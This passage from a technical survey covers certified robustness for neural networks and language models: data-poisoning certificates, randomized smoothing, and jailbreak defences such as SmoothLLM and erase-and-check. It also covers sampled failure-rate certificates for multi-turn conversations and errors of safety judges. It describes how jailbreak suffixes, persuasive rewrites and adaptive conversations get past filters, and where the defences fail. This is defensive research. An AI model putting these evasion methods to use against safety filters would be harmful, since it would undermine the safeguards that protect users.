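The barrier's radii are larger, but its guarantee is weaker. The theorem states that accuracy holds for all poisonings within the radius, "with the violation probability of at most ε", but the proof covers only a share 1 − ε of the poisoning scenarios drawn from the sampling distribution. For the MNIST network, ε is 0.5% at 99.99% confidence. The samples came from particular attacks, so a stronger attack could lie entirely within the remaining 0.5%. Taheri and colleagues say that the method needs no knowledge of the attack. This is true of the calculation, but the guarantee still depends on which attacks produced the samples.

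If 1,800 networks trained on freshly poisoned data were all accurate enough, the clean-trials rule would give the same 0.5% bound at the same confidence, without a barrier. The barrier's conditions are also meant to hold at every training step, but the samples come only from the start and end of training runs.

A barrier would add more if someone could prove its conditions for all weights and all permitted poisonings, but fitting it to data does not prove them. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) warns that a learned barrier that appears sound on its training data may fail elsewhere. The stochastic version is also harder to check, because its third condition concerns an average over the noise and a single training step shows only one outcome.

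Deterministic methods avoid sampling. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) bounds all the weights that poisoned training could produce, although Taheri and colleagues object that such bounds get looser as training goes on. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives exact answers for one set of starting weights and one order of the data. Fixing both removes the randomness, but a run with a different seed needs a new certificate.

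### Smoothing over the training data

The smoothing theorem applies to any function, including one that takes a whole training set, trains a network on it and classifies a single test image. The defender trains many networks, each on a differently randomized copy of the data, and returns the class that most of them predict. If the majority is large enough, no permitted change to the original training data can alter the result.

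*Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) describes a version of randomized smoothing for attackers who change training labels, in which the defender flips labels at random. Suppose there are two classes, the defender flips each label with probability 20%, and 99% of the resulting networks choose class A for a given input. By the Neyman–Pearson argument, an attacker who changes two labels can cut A's share to 84% at worst. Changing three could cut it to 48%, which is less than half, so the certificate covers only two changes.

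Training a separate network for every vote takes a lot of compute. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* avoids this for linear classifiers by calculating a deterministic bound instead of sampling.

The defender can certify against changes to the training images by adding Gaussian noise to them, but the certified radius then limits the combined ℓ2 size of all the changes. With 1,000 trained networks, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most 2.46σ at 99.9% confidence. If the attacker changes 10,000 images equally, that allows only 0.025σ per image. The barrier method's radius applies to each image separately, however many the attacker changes.

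In return, smoothing guarantees the result for each test image separately, against every poisoning within its limits. The barrier certificate concerns average accuracy on a test set, which barely changes when an attacker makes the network misclassify one chosen person's photograph.

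## Certificates for language models

Certificates for text, like those against label flipping, count changes instead of measuring distances. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an attacker can't change one by a small amount such as 8/255. The threat model limits how many tokens or characters the attacker may substitute, insert or delete. But adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, so an answer that stays the same under every one-word edit is sometimes wrong.

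Most of this work concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request it was trained to refuse. Many jailbreaks add a string of characters that looks like gibberish. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that an attacker who does this has no reason to hide the change from human readers, and that the added text can be longer than the request. Earlier certificates for text often assumed small edits or synonym swaps, so they don't apply to these attacks.

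A language model's output is also harder to check than a class label. A model can refuse or comply in many ways, so another model, the judge, has to classify each response as harmful or harmless. The certificate therefore covers only the judge's verdicts.

### Smoothing over tokens

The smoothing argument carries over to text if random edits take the place of Gaussian noise. Suppose a safety filter labels prompts as harmful or safe, and the defender masks each token with probability β before running it. Let p be the share of masked copies that the filter labels harmful. If the attacker substitutes r tokens, the noise masks all of them with probability β^r, and such a copy could equally well have come from the original prompt. The share under attack therefore satisfies

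p′ ≥ p − (1 − β^r).

With p = 0.99 and a majority vote, masking 90% of the tokens certifies six substitutions, because the probability that all six substituted tokens are masked is about 0.9⁶, or 0.53. Masking half of the tokens or fewer certifies none. The harmful requests that Kumar and colleagues used average about 16 tokens, so masking 90% leaves only one or two, too few for any filter to reliably recognise a harmful request.

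Replacing tokens with random ones gives almost the same limit when the vocabulary is large, since a random replacement almost never matches the attacker's token. Random deletion is a suitable defense against attackers who insert tokens. The noise deletes all r inserted tokens with probability β^r, which leaves an ordinary noisy copy of the original prompt, so p′ is at least β^r·p.

A safety filter can do better without a majority vote. Wrongly flagging a safe prompt is usually less serious than missing a harmful one, so the defender can flag a prompt even if only a small share of its masked copies look harmful. With a threshold close to zero, masking only 10% of the tokens certifies two substitutions if p is slightly above 0.99.

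*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a threshold of 0.000046 and a second model that turns each noisy copy back into readable text. It draws a million copies of each prompt to bound p at 99% confidence for each prompt separately. With 50 prompts per configuration, computing all the certificates took about two weeks on eight graphics cards.

A deployed filter with this threshold would also require a lot of computation, because it would need about 100,000 copies of a prompt for a 99% chance that the sample includes at least one harmful copy when the true share of harmful copies is at the threshold. A safe prompt would exceed the threshold if the filter wrongly flagged more than about one copy in 22,000.

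### SmoothLLM and fragile attacks

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) proposed a defence that needs less computation and protects the language model itself. SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt (typically 20 or fewer), randomly changes q% of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A judge labels each response, and the system returns one whose label matches the majority.

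So few copies can support a guarantee only because SmoothLLM assumes something about the attack. Robey and colleagues call an attack string k-unstable if it stops working exactly when at least k of its characters change. If w is the probability that a random copy changes at least k of them, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ (N choose t) · w^t · (1 − w)^(N−t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

In a simplified case, the attack string has 100 characters, and each changes independently with probability 0.1 in every copy of the prompt. At least five characters change with probability 0.976. If five changes are enough to disable the attack (k = 5), a vote over ten copies fails about three times in 100 million attempts. If the true k is 15, the changes disable the attack in only 7% of copies, and the vote stops it about once in 2,700 attempts. The defender supplies k, and the formula does not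 test whether that value is correct.

This is a major difference from the smoothing of Cohen and colleagues, which measures the vote share on the given input and assumes nothing about the attack. Here k is a property of a string the attacker chooses, and the attacker can look for strings that still work after more changes.

The assumption is also almost always false if taken literally, because it requires every string of the same length that differs from the attack string in k or more characters to fail. If two successful attack strings of equal length differ in at least k characters, neither is k-unstable. Random changes are very unlikely to turn one into the other, so this flaw weakens the proof more than the defence.

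In experiments, gibberish strings found by automated search succeeded 98% of the time against undefended Vicuna and 51% against undefended Llama 2, two open models from 2023. SmoothLLM with more than six copies cut both rates to below 1%. An attack adapted to SmoothLLM did no better, but Robey and colleagues had to optimise it against a stand-in because the real defence has no gradient to follow.

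The defence was weaker against attacks in which another language model rewrites the request persuasively, and only halved their success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. These attacks depend on the meaning of the request, which often survives a few changed characters. Changing characters also makes ordinary answers worse. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

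### A probabilistic version of the assumption

In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested k-instability on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna and found no sharp cut-off. The success rate of attacks fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, then levelled off above zero. They therefore call a string (k, ε)-unstable if it works with probability at most ε once k or more of its characters have changed.

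To estimate k and ε, they generate attacks from 500 harmful requests, change i characters in each attack string, and fit the curve

success rate = a·e^(−bi) + c.

For gibberish strings against Llama 2, with characters changed at scattered positions, the fitted values are a = 0.292, b = 0.376 and c = 0.013. An organisation that accepts ε = 0.05 sets k to the smallest i at which the curve is below 5%, which is 6. In the paper's example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and the defence changes 24. At least six changes land in the attack string 97.8% of the time, so a copy disables the attack with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 0.93. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies for a 95% success rate. By their formula, three would be enough, and ten would give 99.998%.

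That last figure is too optimistic, because the curve averages over many attack strings, while the formula needs ε for the particular string used. Suppose 5% of strings survive any number of changes and the rest always fail after six. The average attack success rate after six changes is then 5%, matching the curve, but the resistant strings always defeat the defence, so its overall success rate cannot exceed 95%, however many copies it uses. Such strings may be the reason the curve flattens at level c.

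The parameters also depend heavily on the set-up. When the defence changes one continuous block of characters instead, the fit for Llama 2 has c = 0.043, and reaching ε = 0.05 takes 28 changed characters. A block of 24 characters is too short, so this version offers no certificate at that ε. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that users must refit the curve for each combination of model and attack, which is impossible for an attack nobody has seen.

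### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues avoid assumptions about how fragile an attack is. Their procedure, erase-and-check, undoes the attack by trying every possibility. Against an attacker who may add up to d tokens at the end of a prompt, it works as follows:

1. Run a safety filter on the prompt as received.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, repeating until d tokens are gone.
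3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of these versions.

If the attacker added at most d tokens, one of the versions is the original request. The filter therefore still recognises any request that it would recognise without the attack, whatever tokens were added. The guarantee involves no noise, and it holds even if the attacker knows everything about the filter.

The certified detection rate is the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests. Llama 2, instructed to act as the filter, detected 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the task, detected all 120 in its test set, which shows with 99.9% confidence that it would detect at least 94.4% of requests from the same source. Without erase-and-check, 12 well-chosen tokens reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

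Requiring only one flagged version is essential, because Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same versions could certify at most d/2 added tokens. Most versions of a longer attack still contain part of it. But every extra check adds a chance of flagging a safe prompt by mistake. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 filter labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly, but its accuracy fell faster when the procedure also considered insertions in the middle.

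The running time depends on where the attacker may put the tokens. For one block inserted anywhere, the number of versions grows with the length of the prompt times d, and checking for blocks of up to 30 tokens with DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds per prompt. If the tokens may be scattered, the procedure must try every subset. A 20-token prompt has 60,460 versions with up to six tokens erased, and checking a prompt at this setting took 28 seconds on average. The test prompts had at most 33 tokens, far fewer than a long document or conversation. Checking a random 30% of the versions is faster and caught over 90% of attacks at the end of the prompt, but it provides no certificate.

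Erase-and-check protects only against added tokens. A reworded request counts as a new request, so the guarantee applies to it only if the filter recognises the new wording as harmful.

### Certificates over prompts and conversations

Some researchers certify how often a model fails on prompts drawn from a stated distribution, rather than trying to cover every edit. They sample prompts independently, have a judge label the responses, and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure rate. This works for any model they can query, even if its weights are secret.

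*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measures whether a model treats demographic groups differently. Each sample is a set of prompts that share a random prefix and differ only in the group they mention. The prefixes are random tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks, or a jailbreak with noise added to its internal representation. Each certificate is a 95% confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased result, computed from 50 samples. For Vicuna-7B, the average interval was 93–100% with random tokens and 73–89% with noisy jailbreaks. An interval of 93–100% is the best that 50 samples can give, since the lower limit is 93% even when all 50 results are unbiased.

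Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, extend the method to conversations. For each of 68 harmful goals, they collect 100 related but less harmful questions and link those with similar meanings. They then define several ways of drawing a conversation at random. One picks questions in random order and puts a jailbreak in front of each with probability 0.2. Another is adaptive and tends to move closer to the harmful goal after the model answers a question and to back away after a refusal.

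A conversation counts as a failure if the judge, GPT-4o, classifies any response as revealing the harmful information. The table gives the median 95% interval for the failure rate, with each interval computed from 50 conversations.

| Model | Chemical and biological, random order with jailbreaks | Cybercrime, random order with jailbreaks | Cybercrime, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5–13.7% | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
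| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.8–20.5% | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2–48.8% | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 55.4–82.1% | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1% | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the intervals do not apply to their successors. With 50 conversations, even a model that never failed would have an upper limit of 7.1% on its failure probability, so the study could not have certified any model as very safe.

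The results depend strongly on the distribution. Claude Sonnet 4 looks fairly safe on cybercrime when the questions come in random order, but much less safe when they are chosen based on its refusals. Wang and colleagues also found that models often answered a question within a conversation that they had refused when it was asked on its own, even when the other questions were not directly related.

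The lower limits also apply to a deliberate attacker. Drawing conversations at random from the adaptive distribution takes little skill and would succeed against gpt-oss-120b at least 32% of the time on a typical cybercrime goal, and a skilled attacker can do at least as well. The upper limits do not bound an attacker's success, because an attacker can choose the worst conversation in the distribution or one outside it. Chaudhary and colleagues say that their certificates describe average-case behaviour, and both papers assume that some prompt will defeat any given model.

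Useful lower limits on the probability of a harmful response are hard to get when such responses are rare. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the Clopper–Pearson lower limit is zero until sampling produces a harmful response.

*BEAVER* (2025) checks each sampled prompt with a deterministic verifier instead of sampling the model's responses, which removes one source of chance. It counts prompts that the verifier cannot settle as not risky, so its lower limit on the share of risky prompts remains valid. With 300 prompts per task, it found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in a privacy test were risky for each of five models.

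A certificate depends on the distribution of prompts, so an assessor has to state that distribution precisely. *Lumos* (2025) is a programming language for this purpose. A Lumos program describes a distribution of prompts, draws independent samples from it and calculates the interval. In *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh extend the approach beyond attacks to certify how often models answer questions correctly, including in precision medicine. They found failures caused by ordinary noise in the prompts.

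### Errors of the safety judge

A Clopper–Pearson interval accounts for sampling error but not for a judge that mislabels responses, and drawing more samples does not correct the mislabelling. Chaudhary and colleagues found that their bias detector agreed with people in 76% of cases. If it disagreed equally often on the certified prompts, the true rate could differ from the measured one by up to 24 percentage points, and the interval of 93–100% would widen to 69–100%.

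Judges can miss jailbreaks or flag harmless responses. Robey and colleagues found that when SmoothLLM changed too many characters, the model often replied that the question made no sense, and several common judges counted this reply as a jailbreak. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses will flag almost 10% of harmless five-response conversations if its errors are independent. That is more than Nova Premier's upper limit on cybercrime, so such a judge could make a perfectly safe model look worse than Nova Premier.

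An assessor can also certify the judge. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) sets aside labelled attacks and calculates an upper limit on the judge's miss rate from the number it misses. If it misses 5 of 500, the limit is about 2.1% at 95% confidence. If the same 500 attacks are used to choose the best of 20 candidate instructions for the judge, the limit needs a correction, and the Bonferroni method raises it to about 3.0%.

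This guarantee assumes that future attacks are independent draws from the same distribution as the labelled ones. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) similarly assumes that the model the judge oversees keeps the same weights, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and method of choosing words, and that the mix of incoming prompts stays the same. The mix may include attacks, but if attackers alter it by changing their methods, the assessor must recalculate the guarantee.

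## Whether a low failure rate protects against an attacker who searches

Many of the certificates described so far bound a failure rate, the share of random perturbations or random prompts that change a model's answer. Researchers disagree about how well such a bound protects against someone who is trying to cause a failure. Because images have so many dimensions, a network can fail on only one random perturbation in 70 million and still be fooled by an attack that uses a perturbation one tenth of the maximum permitted size.

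### A boundary that noise almost never reaches

Suppose an input has 3,072 values, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and perturbations are drawn uniformly from the ℓ2 ball of radius 1. Suppose also that the decision boundary near this input is flat and 0.1 away. An attacker who knows which direction the boundary lies in can change the network's answer with a perturbation of size just over 0.1.

A random perturbation is about ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, but its direction is random. Its length is spread over 3,072 coordinates, so its component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.018. The boundary is 5.5 standard deviations away, and about 1.4 perturbations in 100 million reach it. This proportion is so small almost entirely because of the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, 44% of random perturbations would cross a boundary at the same distance.

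An assessor who knew that the boundary was flat could calculate the distance to it from the failure rate, but useful distances correspond to rates far too small to establish by counting failures. A distance of 0.5, for example, corresponds to a rate of about 10⁻¹⁹⁴.

A real network's boundary may not be flat, and without assuming something like flatness, no failure rate implies a safe radius. For example, the failures could fill a ball of radius 0.01 that almost touches the input. In 3072 dimensions, that ball occupies 0.01³⁰⁷², or 10⁻⁶¹⁴⁴, of the volume of the larger ball of radius 1. Even a failure rate of zero doesn't rule out a nearby failure, because the network could fail at a single point, which has probability zero.

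Randomized smoothing turns tolerance to noise into a certified radius, but that radius applies only to the smoothed classifier. If the network failed on 1.4 in 100 million Gaussian perturbations with σ = 0.018, its smoothed version would have a certified radius of 0.1.

Trained networks show the same gap between noise and attacks. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 network to withstand most uniform noise of up to 8/255 per value. On 88.55% of test images, at most 1% of the noise led to a wrong answer. Under a PGD attack of the same size, the network classified only 0.71% of images correctly, compared with 1.25% for an ordinary network.

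### Searching for the least favourable distribution

Wang and colleagues propose a measure for assessors who do not know the true perturbation distribution. Non-parametric probabilistic robustness (NPPR) is the lowest survival probability over a whole set P of distributions inside the ball:

NPPR(x) = min over D in P of Pr[h(x + u) = y], with u drawn from D,

where y is the correct label. (Strictly, it is an infimum, since no single distribution may attain the lowest value.) Averaged over inputs, NPPR lies between the two older measures:

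worst-case robustness ≤ NPPR ≤ probabilistic robustness.

The second inequality holds for any distribution in P, because a minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at one of its members. The first inequality holds at each input. If some distribution gives a survival probability below 1, at least one perturbation in the ball causes a failure, so worst-case robustness at that input is 0. If no distribution does, NPPR is 1, and worst-case robustness cannot be higher.

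To estimate NPPR, Wang and colleagues train a second, much smaller network to produce harmful noise:

1. The small network reads the classifier's internal features for an image, together with the image's label. The classifier itself stays fixed.
2. It outputs the settings of a Gaussian mixture, a distribution made of several Gaussians (seven in the main results), from which the method draws a coarse pattern.
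3. The method enlarges the pattern to the size of the image by smooth interpolation and limits the change to each value.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the small network so that the noise lowers the correct class's score relative to its closest rival.
5. After 50 passes through the training data, the method draws fresh noise for the test images and counts how often the answer survives.

The table shows survival rates at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, as percentages of the images that each network classifies correctly without noise. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks.

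| Network and dataset | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Learned distribution | PGD, 3 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 97.21 | 95.28 | 76.29 | 3.10 | 0.00 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 94.94 | 92.42 | 86.84 | 5.80 | 0.00 |
| WideResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 96.25 | 94.20 | 81.32 | 6.94 | 0.01 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.36 | 89.08 | 74.53 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 91.48 | 86.51 | 58.65 | 2.45 | 0.02 |
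| ResNet18, TinyImageNet | 95.17 | 92.26 | 53.20 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 fails on 24% of draws from the learned distribution, compared with 5% for Gaussian noise, but AutoAttack makes it fail on every image. At smaller radii, the learned distribution's effect is closer to that of ordinary noise. At 4/255, 96.77% of answers hold under the learned distribution and 99.71% under uniform noise, but only 34.91% hold under a ten-step PGD attack.

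### Why the search misses the minimum

Wang and colleagues describe NPPR as a conservative estimate, a lower bound on how robust the network could be under unknown noise. NPPR as defined is such a bound, but the computed figures are not. AutoAttack found a failing perturbation for every CIFAR-10 image that ResNet18 had classified correctly. Unless those perturbations are isolated points, noise drawn from narrow distributions centred on them would also make the network fail almost every time. If P includes such distributions, the true minimum is close to 0%, and the computed 76.29% is only an upper bound on it.

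An appendix to the paper acknowledges that searching a limited family of distributions can give a higher answer than searching all of P, but not a lower one. It bounds the difference by the total variation distance between the worst distribution and the nearest Gaussian mixture. When the worst distribution is concentrated at a single point, this distance is 1 and the bound allows any difference.

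In the experiments, the limits on the family mattered a great deal. One version of the method omitted the enlarging step, which rules out fine pixel-by-pixel patterns, and brought ResNet18's survival rate on CIFAR-10 down to 36.92%. Wang and colleagues left this version out of their main results because its training was unstable and it would be hard to use on larger images.

The optimizer also fails to find the minimum within the family. The paper proves that letting the noise depend on the image cannot raise the true minimum, yet the estimated survival rate was higher with image-dependent noise (84.17%) than with one distribution shared by all images (73.25%). A longer search also lowered the survival rate under a single learned Gaussian, from 50% after 100 passes to 34% after 500 on a small subset of CIFAR-10.

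Some harmless-looking changes do more damage than the learned noise. With mild motion blur, ResNet18's accuracy on TinyImageNet fell to 34% of its normal level, below the 53% in the table for the learned noise. This does not contradict the theorem, because blur can change pixels by more than 16/255. The learned distribution was still a better guide to this drop than uniform noise, under which the model kept 95% of its answers.

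### Attackers who only guess

Defenders of probabilistic robustness can reply that many threats do not involve a search. Zhao, for example, recommends using failure rates for faults that arise by chance. Wang and colleagues also include "unsophisticated random attacks", in which someone submits noisy inputs until one works.

A low failure rate is reassuring for random faults, provided the assessor converts it into suitable units. Zhao notes that engineers usually count failures per unit of time for a system that runs continuously. With a camera that takes 30 frames a second, even a risk of 1.4 in 100 million per frame would produce about one failure every four weeks.

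If the failure rate is p, an attacker who guesses needs about 1/p tries on average to find a failure. In the flat-boundary example this is 73 million tries, which would take 14 years at ten a minute but only 20 hours at a thousand a second. The protection therefore depends on how quickly the attacker can submit inputs, and an attacker with a copy of the network is limited only by computing power. Certified failure rates are usually much higher than in this example. At ε = 0.001, guessing may take only about 1,000 tries.

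The 1/p rule assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failed tries. Suppose the service in the flat-boundary example returns class scores, and the difference between the top two scores changes linearly with the input. The attacker can then change one input value at a time and measure how the difference changes. After 3,073 queries, one for the original image and one for each of its 3,072 values, the attacker knows the exact direction of the boundary. This attack needs no access to the weights and uses about 24,000 times fewer queries than guessing.

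The learned distribution does not describe a very plausible attacker either. Fitting it to ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 requires the network's gradients and about an hour on one graphics card, and the resulting noise succeeds on a quarter of tries. An attacker with the same access could run AutoAttack, which took 30 seconds in the paper's timings and succeeded on every image.

### Measures between the average and the worst case

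Some researchers want a measure that takes rare failures seriously without letting a single point decide the result. Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, argue that this is probably what most people want from robustness. Worst-case measures can give full weight to regions that random perturbations would practically never reach, while averages can hide small regions where the loss is high. If ℓ(u) is the network's loss under a perturbation u, they propose

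(E[ℓ(u)^q])^(1/q), with u drawn from the perturbation distribution.

The measure equals the average loss at q = 1 and approaches the maximum loss as q grows. If the loss is 10 on one perturbation in 100 million and 0.1 on all the others, the measure is 0.1 at q = 1, 1.6 at q = 10 and 8.3 at q = 100.

Plain sampling cannot estimate this measure for large q, because the result depends mostly on rare perturbations that the sample will miss. Rice and colleagues instead raise an exponent t from 0 to q in small steps. At each step they draw a perturbation with probability proportional to its original probability times ℓ(u)^t, so the draws shift towards higher losses as t increases. The estimate is the geometric mean of the losses from all the draws. In the example with q = 10, the draws typically have a loss of 0.1 until t reaches 4 and a loss of 10 after that, which gives 0.1^0.4 × 10^0.6, or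 about 1.6.

The estimate converges to the true value as the number of draws grows, but the theorem gives no error bound for a finite run. As in multi-level splitting, the draws come from a chain of small moves, so a run can miss an isolated region of failures.

Robey and colleagues object that q has no clear meaning for a user. They instead use a tolerance ρ, ignoring the worst fraction ρ of perturbations. Their measure, the ρ-essential supremum, is the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction ρ of perturbations. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, an input fails the test only when its failure rate is above ρ.

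This measure is easier to interpret, but with any positive ρ, an attacker may still find a perturbation that it ignores. In the example, the measure is 0.1 for every ρ of at least one in 100 million, so it misses the rare large loss. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) considers a graded version in which an input with failure rate p has a loss of min(p/ρ, 1). This version also becomes stricter as ρ approaches zero.

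Robey and colleagues also prove that, for two classes of Gaussian data and a linear classifier, the loss of ordinary accuracy from requiring probabilistic robustness vanishes as the number of dimensions grows, for every ρ above zero. The loss from requiring worst-case robustness does not vanish. They take this as evidence that worst-case training is too conservative. But the geometry suggests that probabilistic robustness reduces accuracy so little because it requires so little distance from the boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary needs to be only 0.042 away to withstand 99% of perturbations from a ball of radius 1. An attacker who searches that ball can still cross any flat boundary less than 1 away.

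### Whether training for one kind of robustness brings the other

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained networks across seven datasets. It found that adversarial training, which uses attacked images, also made networks robust to random noise, whereas training on random noise gave them almost no protection against strong attacks.

The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. CVaR, the practical version of Robey and colleagues' method, minimises the average loss over the worst share ρ of sampled perturbations. AT-PR is a hybrid that searches for the failing point with the widest region of failures around it and trains on it. The noise columns cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, while the AutoAttack column covers all test images.

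| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Correct under AutoAttack | Survival, noise up to 0.03 | Survival, noise up to 0.1 | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 61.65% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 82.32% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0% | 98.67% | 78.62% | 61 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 96.59% | 30 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 97.01% | 160 |

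The CVaR network classified 33% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack but none under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would have made it look fairly robust.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness to noise comes "for free" with adversarial training, and suggest that separate methods for it may have little practical use. But adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, which the noise columns leave out. Multiplying the noise figures by ordinary accuracy gives a rough figure for all test images. With noise of up to 0.03, the noise-trained network is right about 93% of the time and the adversarially trained one about 84%. At 0.1, the adversarially trained network does better, at about 81% against 78%. A user who expects only mild random noise would do better with noise training, which also takes less computation.

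The same choice of images explains why *PRBench* and Robey and colleagues rank the methods differently. Robey and colleagues count all test images, which measures how often the system is right under noise. By that count, their method beats PGD training on CIFAR-10, with 88.55% of images within the 1% tolerance against 82.32%. Zhang and colleagues consider it a flaw to include images that the network already misclassifies. Dividing by ordinary accuracy removes most of the effect of those images and measures how stable the network's correct answers are. PGD training then leads by about 98% to 94%.

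A newer method gives up some protection against attacks to gain more against noise. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, prove a lower bound on probabilistic robustness and train the network to raise it. They write the bound in terms of how far apart two distributions are, one concentrated near the original image and the other where the network's loss is high. Several terms cancel, however, and what remains is Markov's inequality:

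failure rate ≤ (average loss under noise) / (smallest loss of any misclassified input).

With the usual cross-entropy loss, the denominator is at least ln 2. For a given denominator, raising the bound therefore means lowering the average loss under Gaussian noise, as ordinary training on noisy images does.

The practical algorithm is closer to adversarial training. It generates attacked images by combining gradient steps with random noise, then gives slightly less weight to those with a high loss. At the suggested setting, an image with a loss of 5 gets half a percent less weight than one with a loss of 0.1.

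For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the new method raised survival under the largest noise tested from 77.03% with PGD training to 80.62%. Accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 45.80% to 32.53%. Zhang and colleagues call the loss of worst-case robustness nominal, but 13 percentage points is a large loss for a gain of less than four if anyone is likely to attack the system. The tradeoff was better on CIFAR-100, with a gain of 13 points under noise and a loss of five under attack.

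### What evidence about attackers would settle the choice

These experiments show how networks respond to noise and to attacks, but they cannot show which of the two a deployed system will face. For random faults, the relevant evidence is a record of the disturbances that sensors and transmission produce, which an assessor can use to estimate a perturbation distribution.

The most useful evidence about attacks would be logs of attempts against similar systems. If each attempt is an independent guess, attempts should succeed at about the failure rate. Suppose an assessor has certified a failure rate of at most one in a million, but the logs contain one success in 10,000 attempts. Guessing would succeed within 10,000 attempts at most about 1% of the time, so the attacker was probably searching, or drawing from a more harmful distribution than the assessor assumed. The assessor could also use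 the logs to learn whether attackers build on their earlier attempts, and how many they make before they give up or the operator blocks them.

The operator also needs to know what attackers can see. An attacker with the weights can use gradients to search for a failure, and one with class scores can estimate those gradients. The search is harder for an attacker who sees only the final answer. If the weights are public, a long record of clumsy attempts is weak evidence about future attacks, because even an unskilled attacker can download a standard attack and run it. A failure rate best describes the risk from an attack when attackers cannot obtain the network, see no scores and get few tries.

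## How large an attack random smoothing can certify

Randomized smoothing does protect against attackers who search, because its certificate covers every perturbation within the radius. The dispute is over whether the radius is large enough to matter. On ImageNet, where an image has 150,528 values, papers often report results at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can change one value by half the brightness range, or about 16,000 values by one step out of 255. But an attacker who changes every value equally uses up the budget at

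0.5 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0013 ≈ 0.33/255,

a third of a brightness step. Image files store whole steps, so as an ℓ∞ guarantee this covers no change at all to a stored image. The customary ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Since 100,000 unanimous votes certify at most 3.8σ, reaching 12.2 would take noise with a standard deviation of over three times the full brightness range.

Smaller images fare better. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.5 converts to 2.3/255.

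### Why the ℓ∞ radius shrinks with dimension

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give equally natural guarantees in other norms. Several papers in 2020 showed that such guarantees are limited for ℓ∞.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise drawn independently for each value from one symmetric distribution. Their proof uses a very simple base classifier, which adds up all d values of the noisy image and returns A if the sum is below a threshold. An attack that raises every value by r raises the sum by dr. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose A gets 99% of the vote under Gaussian noise. The threshold is then 2.33 standard deviations away, and A loses its majority when dr = 2.33σ√d, which gives

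r = 2.33σ/√d.

With Gaussian noise, the largest ℓ∞ radius that can be proved from vote shares alone is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, which is what the simple conversion already gives. For ℓp norms between ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the divisor is d^(1/2 − 1/p), which rises from 1 at p = 2 to √d as p goes to infinity.

Other independent noise with the same variance can do only a little better. Chebyshev's inequality limits how far away the threshold can be, so at a 99% share the largest attack that can be certified is at most 7.07σ/√d. With σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, Gaussian noise certifies attacks of up to 0.76/255, and no other noise of this type can certify more than 2.3/255.

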